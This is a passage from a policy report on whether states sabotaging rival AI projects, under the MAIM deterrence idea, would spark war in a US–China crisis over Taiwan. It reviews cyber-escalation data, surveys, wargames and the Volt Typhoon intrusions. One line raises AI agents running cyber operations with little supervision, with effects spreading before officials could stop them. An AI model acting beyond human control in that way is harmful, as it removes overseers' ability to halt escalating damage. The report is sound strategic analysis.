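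Spreading damage would not always push toward war. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that a military cannot be sure any complex operation will work if an enemy may have penetrated its systems. Fearon thinks this doubt could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides had it to a similar degree. An amphibious landing is among the most complex military operations, so Chinese commanders who found tampering in one AI system might well hesitate to order a landing. The doubt would do less to deter a blockade.

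### Showing where the attacks will stop

A limited attack stays limited only if the victim believes nothing worse is coming, and it may not believe this if it cannot see what alarmed the attacker and so cannot tell what would satisfy it. The RAND commentary argued that governments would not know when a rival's AI had become dangerous, and would watch each other so nervously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

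MIRI argues that the proposed remedy is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. But a state must be able to monitor its rival before it can threaten to act on what the rival is doing, and the inspections were supposed to provide that monitoring. MIRI suggests that the state would need a different threat for leverage, and in a Taiwan crisis a blockade would be the obvious candidate.

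Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguity. American generals have indicated that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how devastating it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws that use vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja say that if governments misunderstood each other despite regular talks, an early and minor attack would itself show that someone had crossed a line.

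The power grid example shows that vagueness can discourage an attack, because the attacker doesn't know what would provoke a response, but not that it can calm a government that has already been attacked. Mueller treats reassurance as inseparable from deterrence, since a rival compares what it would lose by fighting with what will happen to it if it holds back. American officials who had lost a training run would want to know whether the power grid or the Pacific fleet was next, and ambiguity would make them harder to reassure.

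The message sent by a minor attack would also be hard to interpret. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, notes that leaders in a crisis tend to see their own moves as harmless and the same moves by an opponent as hostile. Each side can therefore escalate while believing it is more restrained than the other. Beijing might think it had shown great restraint by disabling a computer instead of seizing an island, but Washington would probably not see it that way. The defense of ambiguity is the weakest of the replies when Taiwan is already in crisis.

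### A deterrent that weakens over time

MAIM works best while frontier AI depends on a few enormous data centers. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that this will last, because better algorithms and faster chips don't require computers to be gathered in one place, and developers are learning to spread a training run across several sites. They may eventually be able to surpass today's most capable systems without a giant data center, in which case sabotage would have slowed AI progress only temporarily. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly expects such a regime to remain stable only while AI projects are easy to see and sabotage.

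Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this, since they see MAIM as temporary. They argue that rivals will not accept inspections without strong pressure, and that mutual vulnerability creates that pressure.

A gradual weakening of a government's ability to sabotage rival AI projects would make no difference within a single crisis, but it could affect how the government approached one. If Chinese planners believed that they would be unable to sabotage American AI projects by 2030, they might see a confrontation over Taiwan in 2028 as one of their last opportunities to do so. They might take risks they would avoid if they expected to have the same options five years later.

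Some critics want to speed up the change. Nobody would have much reason to attempt sabotage if it achieved nothing. Mazarr proposes that both governments pledge not to attack each other's AI, while the United States hides, disperses and defends its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor making the AI industry more resilient, without trying to limit how fast it advances.

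The proponents' objection to fortified data centers applies here too, though much depends on timing. American companies could spread their computing across more sites over several calm years without causing much alarm, but doing so in two weeks, with warships off Taiwan, would be far more provocative.

### Whether a race without sabotage would be safer

Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. They argue that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if nobody had proposed a doctrine of sabotage. They expect that without some agreed structure, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to preventive war.

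*Against racing to AGI* grants that deterrence raises the risk of military escalation, including nuclear escalation, but says that racing raises it too, and does not determine which is worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage and in one where the American government races for control of AI. It rates the risk as middling in a world where private companies carry on with little interference. These ratings are judgments by researchers who favor an international halt over all three scenarios.

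The comparison is a good answer to anyone who wants the United States to race and thinks this would avoid a confrontation. It is less helpful to a president facing a failed training run and a Chinese fleet at the same time. China could sabotage American AI whether or not anyone had endorsed MAIM, so American officials would suspect sabotage either way. As MAIM's proponents hope, knowing the doctrine could make officials less likely to see an attack as the start of a war, but it could also make them quicker to decide that the failure was deliberate.

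### The stability–instability paradox

Much of this disagreement draws on an older idea about nuclear weapons. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1961 that when neither side can win a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight at lower levels because it expects the other to stop well short of mutual destruction. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. By this logic, China and the United States might sabotage each other's AI projects fairly freely under MAIM because both have secure nuclear forces.

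Johnson distinguishes two readings of the paradox. On the usual one, the nuclear stalemate leaves only a negligible chance that a minor conflict will escalate to nuclear war. On the other, the danger never goes away, and states exploit it by deliberately letting a crisis become more dangerous in the hope that their opponent will back down first. Johnson prefers the second reading and illustrates it with two fictional crises in the Taiwan Strait, in which military AI contributes to nuclear use that neither government had planned. These stories are useful for testing assumptions, but they are not evidence of what would happen. The historical evidence is also thin, since most research on the paradox concerns the United States and the Soviet Union or India and Pakistan.

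The usual reading supports the proponents' case as long as AI is the only dispute. It explains why sabotage might be common and why a victim might put up with it, much as the two teams did in MIRI's tabletop exercises. It also makes the American threat of nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack harder to believe.

In a Taiwan crisis, the confidence that makes sabotage seem safe could also make a blockade seem safe. Beijing might judge that neither would lead to nuclear war and do both. Washington might make the same judgment about disabling a Chinese data center and sending a convoy through the strait. Each step could be tolerable by itself, but the other side would have to respond to them together. The paradox therefore gives more support to the critics here.

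It also assumes that the nuclear stalemate is secure, and a central fear behind MAIM is that superintelligence would end it. Fearon thinks this fear is mistaken. A threatened state could use decoys, move its missile launchers or smuggle a bomb past any missile defense, and no attacker could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. If leaders in Beijing and Washington agreed with Fearon, they would have more confidence in the stalemate and less reason to sabotage anyone's AI. If they disagreed, they would be most tempted to attack a project when they trusted the stalemate least.

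## The case that a Taiwan war would cause the sabotage

Most of the debate over MAIM is about what would follow from attacking an AI project. The third position is that a war over Taiwan would come first and lead to such attacks. China and the United States could end up in that war for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an election in Taipei or a collision between two ships. Once they were at war, a commander could order an attack on a data center without having any theory of superintelligence. Until then, on this view, both governments have strong reasons to do little more than spy on each other's AI projects.

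### Reasons to hold back in peacetime

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected the main arguments on both sides of the MAIM debate, and several suggest that China might do little even if American AI frightened it. Chinese leaders could expect fierce retaliation, especially for a physical attack on American soil. Delaney also notes that governments have grown used to cyberattacks, but that strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside the norms of international behavior. To order one, Beijing would have to rethink much of its foreign and military policy, possibly at short notice.

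China might also prefer copying American work to disabling it, as Mueller suggested. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if an American company soon trains an AI system that can replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. If China had that kind of access, it would risk losing it by sabotaging the company.

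Most American and Chinese data centers are also on home soil, which shields them from all but the most aggressive attacks, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. It adds that defense planners will have to consider sabotage and missile strikes if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen huge sites.

A war over Taiwan would remove some of these reasons for restraint. Each side would already be retaliating against the other, and there would be little trade or goodwill left to protect, so Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. But the fear of nuclear war would remain, and might grow. Delaney points out that if China fired a long-range missile at the United States, Washington apparently could not tell that it was not nuclear. Beijing would therefore have good reason to rely on hackers and saboteurs even in wartime.

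One reader who commented on Delaney's review thought China was about 95% likely to use mild sabotage, mainly cyberattacks, but only about 20% likely to attempt direct strikes. The reader suggested that an attack on Taiwan to disrupt the American chip supply could make such strikes seem normal in Beijing. These are one person's guesses, but if they are roughly right, a war would mainly affect how severe the sabotage became. It would hardly affect whether sabotage happened, because the mild kind would already be going on. The third position is therefore more convincing as a claim about strikes that destroy data centers than about milder sabotage that spoils training runs.

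### The record of attacks on nuclear programs

An article in Good Authority, a political science publication, found that most attacks by states on one another's nuclear facilities came during wars already under way. It counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, both countries Israel had fought before. According to the article, peacetime strikes are rare because governments without a current conflict seldom feel threatened enough to accept the risks.

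That count is now out of date. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites along with many military targets, and the United States joined in about a week later. Israel and Iran had exchanged missile fire the year before, but the June strikes started a new war. This case weakens the view that war leads to sabotage more often than sabotage leads to war.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, examines every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not reliably hold states back. States were more likely to attack when they believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or otherwise act aggressively. By this logic, a Chinese government sufficiently afraid of American superintelligence might attack without waiting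 for a war. But a war over Taiwan would also convince each government that the other was aggressive, so the same finding predicts more sabotage once fighting starts.

As with Stuxnet, none of the targets could have retaliated with hundreds of nuclear weapons. The closest parallel may be the attack on China's nuclear program that American officials considered in the early 1960s and decided against.

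Wartime attacks may also achieve less than peacetime ones. *Attacking the Atom* analyzed 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007 and found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime attacks were less successful, often because the operation failed or the attacker did not know where the important facilities were. Large data centers are much easier to find than secret laboratories, but a country at war would be guarding them and might already have disconnected them from outside networks. A war could therefore bring many more attacks on AI projects without delaying them for long.

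### Delaney's estimates, applied to a crisis

Delaney's probabilities for the three premises of MAIM help show how much a Taiwan crisis might matter. Delaney gave a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to bring down the Communist Party or end China's status as a great power, a 60% chance that Chinese attacks then cause a six-month delay, and a 60% chance that Washington then backs down, for a combined probability of about 25%.

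The more important outcome for the risk of war is that China attacks and Washington refuses to back down. Its probability is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%, based on Delaney's figures.

If Chinese ships surrounded Taiwan, Beijing might be more willing to attack an AI project, so the second figure could rise from 60% to 80%. Washington might be less willing to give way, because a concession over AI would look like a concession over Taiwan, so the third could fall from 60% to 40%. The first figure stays at 70%. The 80% and 40% are illustrative and are not Delaney's.

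| Outcome | Delaney's figures | Illustrative crisis |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be left powerless | 30% | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% | 14% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% | 22% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% | 34% |

The chance that China attacks and Washington resists doubles, while the chance of successful deterrence falls slightly. The doubling requires both a rise in China's readiness to attack and a fall in American willingness to back down. With only the first, the chance of a resisted attack would reach about 22%, and with only the second, about 25%.

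Washington could refuse to back down without going to war. It could repair the damage and move the work to better-protected sites. It could also protest, or sabotage a Chinese project in return. Some fraction of that 34% would lead to fighting, but Delaney does not estimate how large that fraction is.

The two changes might also partly cancel out. Delaney notes that China may be less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response. If Chinese leaders saw that Washington was unwilling to compromise, they could decide to leave American data centers alone, and the second figure might then stay near 60% or even fall. The 25% calculation treats the three premises as largely independent, but they probably would not be in a crisis over Taiwan.

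The reader who separated mild sabotage from direct strikes put the first premise at about 90%, arguing that Beijing would take AI seriously after suffering a few AI-assisted cyberattacks. Another reader thought 70% was too high, arguing that senior party officials would find talk of superintelligence outlandish and that Chinese technology companies could always assure them that China was only slightly behind. If the second reader is right, fear of superintelligence would seldom lead to sabotage in peacetime, and a war would be the more likely cause.

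The table describes a crisis short of war. Once American and Chinese forces were fighting, whether Washington would back down over AI would matter less. American leaders would be deciding whether to keep fighting for Taiwan, and a damaged data center would be one loss among many. China's motive could also change. It might attack a data center because the American military used it, even if nobody in Beijing expected a superintelligence to be built there. Iran's wartime strikes on data centers provide some precedent.

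However, China might have little reason to sabotage training runs in a short war, because a model six months from completion couldn't help defend an island that fell in three weeks. American officials believe China has learned from the wars in Iran and Ukraine that an invasion must move quickly, according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chinese commanders planning a quick invasion would probably give priority to the computers that American forces were already using. The leading AI projects would become more attractive targets in a long blockade or a stalled war.

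### Whether war or advanced AI comes first

A simple argument about timing once supported the third position. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* objects that AI forecasters usually assume any war over Taiwan would be largely about AI. In one scenario it criticizes, China blockades the island as late as 2034, and only because the United States had launched cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. It argues that war could easily start for older reasons, before either government had begun to take AGI seriously.

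When the essay appeared, the prediction market Manifold gave about a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The essay called the first figure a little high and noted that the markets probably did not count blockades. Some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, had median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s. There were therefore several years in which a war could start before superintelligence arrived.

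Leaders might then recognize AGI's importance during the war. The essay predicts that this would lead to attacks on fabs and data centers, secret crash programs, and very little cooperation on safety. It adds that the two countries might sabotage each other enough to delay AGI considerably. Losing Taiwanese chips would also slow AI progress, though it is less clear which country would lose more.

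According to the essay, anyone confident that superintelligence will be well on its way before 2030 should give the argument less weight. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, objected in the comments that the essay misrepresented when the group expected advanced AI.

Forecasts have since moved sharply against the essay. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, wrote that they all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The largest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's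 AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

American officials, however, increasingly doubt that China will invade before 2028, according to The Straits Times. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has disrupted the armed forces and left only two active members, one of them Xi, on the seven-seat commission that runs them. Beijing also wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials expect the danger to rise if the DPP wins a fourth term. The party did well in November's local elections, though Ha notes that it failed to defeat Kuomintang incumbents in key cities. The assessment comes from a few unnamed officials and concerns an invasion, so it is weak evidence about the likelihood of a blockade.

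On current forecasts, AI that can automate AI research would arrive in 2027, and the risk of an invasion would be greater from 2028. The third position therefore depends more on peacetime restraint than it did when advanced AI seemed a decade away. Back then, war was likely to come before either government had much reason to sabotage the other's projects. Now China might have to watch an American company approach superintelligence for a year or more before any war over Taiwan. If fear of superintelligence is enough to make a government attack, the attack would come during that period.

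The important date is when leaders start to take the technology seriously, which may be after it arrives. But the American and Chinese governments have already set up talks with "Super Intelligence" in the name, so it is now harder to argue that neither would be aware of the technology when a war began.

### Concessions, and evidence that could settle the matter

People who hold the third position can accept much of the case for limited sabotage. They also expect governments to tolerate minor interference in peacetime, but they attribute this restraint to ordinary caution about attacking a nuclear power. If they are right, an agreed escalation ladder for AI adds little to that caution and might not last through the first week of a war.

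People who hold this view still have to concede that attacks on data centers in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could spread a war around Taiwan to American and Chinese soil. That would be spillover, because the sabotage would have widened the war even though it had not started it.

Sabotage could come before a war over Taiwan without causing it. If Beijing had already decided to invade, it might disable American AI systems a few days before the first landing. The decision to go to war would then have caused both the sabotage and the invasion. The failed training run described at the start of this report could be such a case.

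The next year or two may provide better evidence. If an American company automates its AI research while the strait is calm, and China does nothing worse than steal secrets even though its leaders are plainly alarmed, that would support the claim of peacetime restraint, though outsiders could not rule out undetected sabotage. If investigators instead traced serious sabotage to China during a calm period, that would count strongly against the claim, and the American response would help decide between the other two positions. A response confined to Chinese AI projects would favor those who think sabotage can stay limited, while sending more weapons or ships to Taiwan would favor the critics.

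In an actual war, an attacker's choice of targets would help reveal its motive. If it hit the data centers serving enemy forces and ignored larger ones training the next frontier model, it would be acting for ordinary military reasons. But if it went out of its way to destroy the training sites, it would probably be acting out of fear of superintelligence, and the war would be more an opportunity to attack them than the reason for doing so.

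## Whether cyber operations escalate: the evidence

MAIM's proponents and critics disagree about how a government would react if it found that a rival had sabotaged its AI project. No government is publicly known to have found this. But states have hacked one another for decades, and researchers who study how the victims respond have mostly found restraint. Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, quoted Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution on an emerging consensus that cyberattacks "aren't unusually escalatory". However, most of the evidence comes from calm periods rather than crises like one over Taiwan.

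### How governments have responded to cyberattacks

The main record of cyber operations between rival states is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness compiled from public reports. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), a Cato Institute paper by Valeriano and Jensen, analyzed an interim version covering 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. In 89 cases, about a third, the victim replied with a cyber operation of its own within a year. Most of these replies (54) were minor, such as defacing a website or briefly flooding it with traffic. Another 25 were American counterstrikes after repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. Victims seldom replied with anything more severe than they had suffered.

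This count leaves out sanctions, criminal charges and military action, so it cannot show how often hacking led to violence. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) knew of no state that had answered another state's cyberattack with armed force. Their main exception is Israel's 2019 airstrike on a building used by hackers working for Hamas, which is not a state. Israel gave a warning, so the building was empty.

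The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a later release of the dataset, with 433 incidents up to 2020. About 61% were espionage, 28% were simple disruptions, and 10.7% were degradation attacks, which aim to damage or destroy part of a network or its functions. The dataset rates severity from one (probing a network) to ten (mass deaths), and no incident rates above six. Victims made concessions in 2.8% of cases, which supports MIRI's doubt that sabotage would make a rival give up.

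Wrecking a training run would be a degradation attack, a category that makes up only 10.7% of the 433 incidents, or about 46. By a statistical rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials probably has a true rate below 3/*n*. If none of the 433 incidents drew an armed response, the chance of one is probably below 0.7% per incident. For the 46 degradation attacks alone, the limit is about 6.5%. Even that limit implies too much certainty, because a handful of governments account for most of the incidents, so the trials were not fully independent. The true figure may be far lower, but the record is too short to establish that. A risk of a few percent per attack would matter if two nuclear powers sabotaged each other's projects several times a year.

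Larger datasets now exist, such as the *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, which covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. But having more incidents does not settle what should count as escalation. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) argues that researchers rarely measure escalation by transparent rules and often use the number or severity of incidents instead. A conflict that spread from computers to trade or troops could look stable by those measures.

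### Why attackers and victims hold back

Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), argue that the nature of cyber operations explains much of this restraint. Because an attacker can plausibly deny an operation, the victim has time to calm down and can let the matter drop without looking weak. Hackers also often prefer to keep collecting information from a rival's network, since damaging it would usually expose and end their access.

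An earlier article by the same pair, which Healey and Jervis summarize, adds practical obstacles to escalation. Hackers may not have an attack ready when a crisis breaks out suddenly. A cyberattack's effects are uncertain and often limited, so a commander who must be sure of disabling a target will probably choose a missile. The victim also has few fitting military responses to a crashed computer.

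Covert AI sabotage fits most of this theory, which also supports Mueller's view that China might prefer to copy American work rather than disable it. But the need for slow preparation restrains cyber operations less than it once did, because AI agents can find software flaws and write the code to exploit them. Most of the research on escalation predates such agents, so it offers little evidence about operations they might run with little supervision, where an unintended effect could spread before any official had time to stop it.

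The Lonergans also identify a narrow exception for operations that threaten nuclear command and control, which could cause inadvertent escalation. Conventional and nuclear weapons both depend on digital systems, and if commercial AI becomes entangled with those systems, as Rehman expects, sabotaging an AI company could fall within the exception.

### Cases that suggest more danger

The cases that fit the theory least well mostly involve slow escalation. According to American intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin was convinced that the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of embarrassing financial records, were a covert American operation. Healey and Jervis say this belief was part of the reason Russia interfered in that year's presidential election. In 2018, American hackers disrupted Russia's main troll farm on the day of the midterm elections. A dataset limited to replies within one year would miss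 the American response. Russia's interference would also be hard to classify as a reply, since Putin was reacting to an operation that Washington may never have carried out. Similarly, if a training run failed because of a bug, a state could mistake the failure for sabotage and retaliate.

Healey and Jervis also see a long upward trend in cyber conflict. The American military's central cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 two decades later, and Iran built up its own hacking force after Stuxnet. Some of this growth could reflect the spread of computers, but Healey and Jervis think attackers have also become bolder. Foreign hackers who broke into American presidential campaigns in 2008 did not publish what they found, but in 2016 Russia released the material it had stolen.

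Albania came closer to involving a military alliance after Iran launched destructive cyberattacks on it in 2022. Its government considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, but only banned Iranian diplomats. As a small country facing Iran, Albania had good reasons to stop there, and it is hard to know whether a great power would have done the same.

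### What people say they would do

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) used a survey experiment to test whether Americans react less strongly to a cyberattack than to a bombing that does the same damage. Schneider (2018) had already presented the design. Nine scenarios of an attack on an American power plant combined three kinds of attack (cyber, conventional and nuclear) with three outcomes (economic damage, deaths and nuclear fallout). The survey measured support for retaliatory air strikes.

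Respondents were far more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a physical attack that did the same damage. Kreps and Schneider call this difference a firebreak, because it could keep a cyber conflict from becoming an armed one. If they are right, hacking a data center would be much safer than firing a missile at it, as Hendrycks and colleagues assume.

Healey and Jervis draw the less comforting conclusion that a rival has more reason to launch a cyberattack if Americans would respond mildly even when it killed people. For example, if hacking a data center instead of bombing it halved the chance of an armed response but made Beijing three times as likely to attack, the overall chance of an armed response would rise by half. The survey measured how Americans would respond to an attack, but not how much more likely a mild response would make one.

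Jensen and Valeriano ran a larger experiment for the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019). They surveyed about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel about a crisis between Green and Purple, two invented nuclear-armed countries with a territorial dispute. In half of the versions, a cyber incident helped set off the crisis, and in half, respondents could include cyber operations in their response.

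Only 9.9% of Americans, 15.8% of Russians and 5.5% of Israelis wanted to escalate. The American figure stayed between 8% and 11% in all four versions, so neither a cyber trigger nor a cyber option made much difference. Having cyber options did seem to reduce American interest in shows of military force, which 66 Americans with those options chose, compared with 110 without them. Among the few Russians who wanted to escalate by cyber means, the most popular choice was to attack the enemy's nuclear command system, though the numbers were too small to mean much.

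Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations offer states a way out of a crisis. Fischerkeller (2022), in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises*, argues that the experiment behind this conclusion could not support it. Respondents decided whether to escalate before they saw the list of possible actions, and the researchers had already labeled some of those actions as de-escalatory. The results therefore show which actions people choose once they have decided to de-escalate, but not whether those actions would calm the other country. When a state sabotages a rival's training run, the rival's reaction is what matters.

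### What players do in wargames

Between 2011 and 2016, the US Naval War College ran a series of crisis games with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. Players could use any instrument of national power. In five of the six games, they launched offensive cyber operations only after attacking with conventional weapons, and many said they feared that hacking could lead to nuclear war. Fischerkeller takes this as evidence that officials see cyber operations in a crisis as highly escalatory. The games also show that this fear can lead players to hold back. But a player who avoids hacking because it seems provocative may also react strongly when someone else does it.

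The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports more cautious behavior. In its games, players acting for Beijing preferred intelligence gathering and diplomatic lobbying to escalatory cyber operations. In a related survey of 800 people, about 52% chose to de-escalate and 18% preferred escalatory offensive options.

The most detailed games concern attacks on nuclear command. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute over a border region. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons for a while, some learned that the enemy had the same weapon against them, and others had both conditions or neither. Each team planned a response to a seizure of the region, and most then planned for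 a full invasion in which the enemy was considering a nuclear strike.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert after the seizure | Used the cyber weapon after the invasion | Used nuclear weapons after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Had the weapon and was vulnerable to one | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
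| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

Vulnerability mostly made players more careful, because they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work. Schneider and colleagues had considered that vulnerable teams might instead panic and strike first. The teams with a cyber weapon took the greatest risks. They tended to trust it, although the briefing described its effects as uncertain, and many combined it with plans for air strikes or other attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Over 30% of the teams without the weapon included it in their invasion plans anyway.

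These results need some caution because the teams were split four ways, so 21% is only a handful of teams. The teams also planned against an opponent that never moved, so the games could not show how a victim would retaliate. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful to see whether even an extreme capability would change behavior.

Still, the games only partly support Fearon's suggestion that doubts about hacked systems could slightly favor peace. The doubts did restrain the vulnerable side, but the other side grew bolder because it was confident in its cyber weapon. If Chinese hackers gained access to AI systems that American forces relied on, Chinese commanders might become more willing to risk a landing on Taiwan. Some vulnerable teams also let lower-ranking officers or machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, which would make an accidental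 launch more likely.

### What changes in a military crisis

Fischerkeller points out that no two nuclear-armed peers have used cyber operations against each other in a militarized crisis, which political scientists define as a confrontation with an important stake, a raised risk of war and pressure to decide quickly. One comparison of a catalog of military disputes with a catalog of crises found that only 23% of the disputes included a crisis. Fischerkeller reviewed the disputes in the cyber dataset and found that none did. With no cases to count, the rule of thumb for rare events sets no limit on the risk.

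The closest cases each involved only one nuclear power. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia responded with economic threats and cyberattacks that flooded Turkish websites with traffic. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people and approved a cyber operation instead. Iran did not respond with violence. Jensen and Valeriano cite both cases as examples of states managing a crisis without military force.

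In both, however, hacking took the place of a military response to something the other side had just done. AI sabotage during a Taiwan crisis would be different if Beijing acted out of fear of superintelligence. The sabotage would give Washington a new grievance and little reason to feel that it had escaped something worse.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) treats a crisis between the United States and China, including one over Taiwan, as a most-likely case for the theory that cyber capabilities create new risks of escalation. If hacking affects a government's willingness to use force at all, the effect should be easiest to see in such a crisis, which makes it a much stronger test than calm years between the same two countries.

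Healey and Jervis expect states to abandon their usual restraint in an acute crisis. A software update can end access to an enemy's network, so a government that expects a war may feel it has to use its access before losing it. American AI companies would probably tighten their security as Chinese ships gathered. A Chinese hacker who had spent two years inside a lab's network might then have only days to act. If the access was about to end anyway, preserving it for spying would no longer be a reason for restraint.

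During a mobilization, the victim would also probably suspect that accidental damage was deliberate, whereas in peacetime it might accept that the damage was a mistake. Fischerkeller lists several ways a cyber operation can do more than its planners intended: the target may be too complex to predict, the damage may spread through connected networks, or a local power failure may cascade across a wider grid.

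Some strategists recommend reversible cyber operations because the victim can back down and recover what it lost. Drawing on Cold War theories of bargaining, Fischerkeller argues that this is a mistake in a crisis, because an attacker that leaves itself an easy way out looks uncommitted, which invites the opponent to push harder. Fischerkeller thinks this is especially likely in a crisis over Taiwan, since Chinese leaders tend to believe that the United States is in decline. The argument is untested, and it applies more to American sabotage meant to frighten Beijing than to sabotage meant only to delay a project.

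The largest gap in the record is that almost none of the past incidents threatened anything the victim saw as essential to its survival. A wrecked training run would probably rate no higher than six on the dataset's severity scale, and incidents at that level have not led to war. But the scale measures damage, not how much the victim's leaders believe they have lost.

### Attacks that governments chose not to make

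Governments may have avoided the cyber operations most likely to start a war, in which case the absence of war so far reflects the attackers' good judgment rather than the victims' tolerance. Suppose a government considered 100 operations, 90 of them almost harmless and ten that each had a one-in-three chance of causing a war. If it carried out only the 90, no war would follow, and nobody could tell from the record how dangerous the other ten were.

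There is some evidence of this kind of caution. Under the Obama administration, American rules required officials from several agencies to review offensive cyber operations and were meant to keep their effects nonlethal and limited. According to Bob Woodward's account, which Valeriano and Jensen quote, when an adviser argued in 2017 for using cyber operations against rival powers, Trump replied that they would "get me in a war". The officials in the Naval War College games had similar fears.

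Healey and Jervis raise the related problem that nearly all of the record comes from the decades after the Cold War, when the major powers were avoiding armed conflict with one another. Hacking may have stayed limited because the times were peaceful, and worsening relations between China and the United States could remove that restraint.

Missing incidents could also bias the record the other way, because a cyberattack that the victim quietly tolerated is less likely to become public than one that led to war. The datasets may therefore understate how much hacking governments put up with, including sabotage they mistook for a technical fault.

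Wildeford and Delaney suggest that fear of retaliation could keep Chinese leaders from sabotaging American AI at all. But MAIM requires governments to be willing to attack what a rival may regard as its most important project. Past restraint is weak evidence that they could do so safely, because it may have depended on governments refusing to attack anything so valuable.

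## Telling AI sabotage from preparation for war

Governments have mostly shown restraint after cyberattacks, but they usually had time to find out what had happened. American officials would have only days if a training run collapsed while Chinese ships were gathering near Taiwan. If investigators found Chinese hackers in the network of the data center's electricity supplier, they would have a good idea who was responsible, but they might not know whether the hackers were spying, sabotaging an AI project or preparing for war.

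### Why one intrusion can serve several purposes

A hacker has to get into a power company's network, learn the layout and avoid notice whether the goal is to copy files, cut off a data center or black out a naval base on the first night of a war. These operations differ mainly in what the hacker does at the end, so a victim who finds the hacker before then sees only the steps that all three share.

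The hackers may not know the purpose either. A government can order a break-in to gather information and decide two years later to use the same access for sabotage. Even a well-placed American spy in Beijing might be unable to find out what an intrusion was for, because the Chinese government might not have decided yet.

Power companies are an especially ambiguous target because they serve everyone in an area. Dominion Energy supplies much of Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. It also supplies Norfolk, which has the US Navy's largest base and one of the busiest ports on the East Coast. Hackers in a network like Dominion's might be targeting any of these customers. China's state grid companies likewise supply cities, bases and data centers across huge areas.

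Investigators could learn more from a blackout than from an intrusion alone. If only a data center lost power, the attacker was probably targeting the AI project. If a port and a military base lost power as well, the attacker might have wanted to disable all three, or might have aimed only at the data center and caused more damage than it intended.

### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented case of hackers waiting inside a rival's infrastructure is Volt Typhoon, a group that American agencies say works for the Chinese state. The agencies first warned about it publicly in May 2023. The fullest official account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New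 Zealand.

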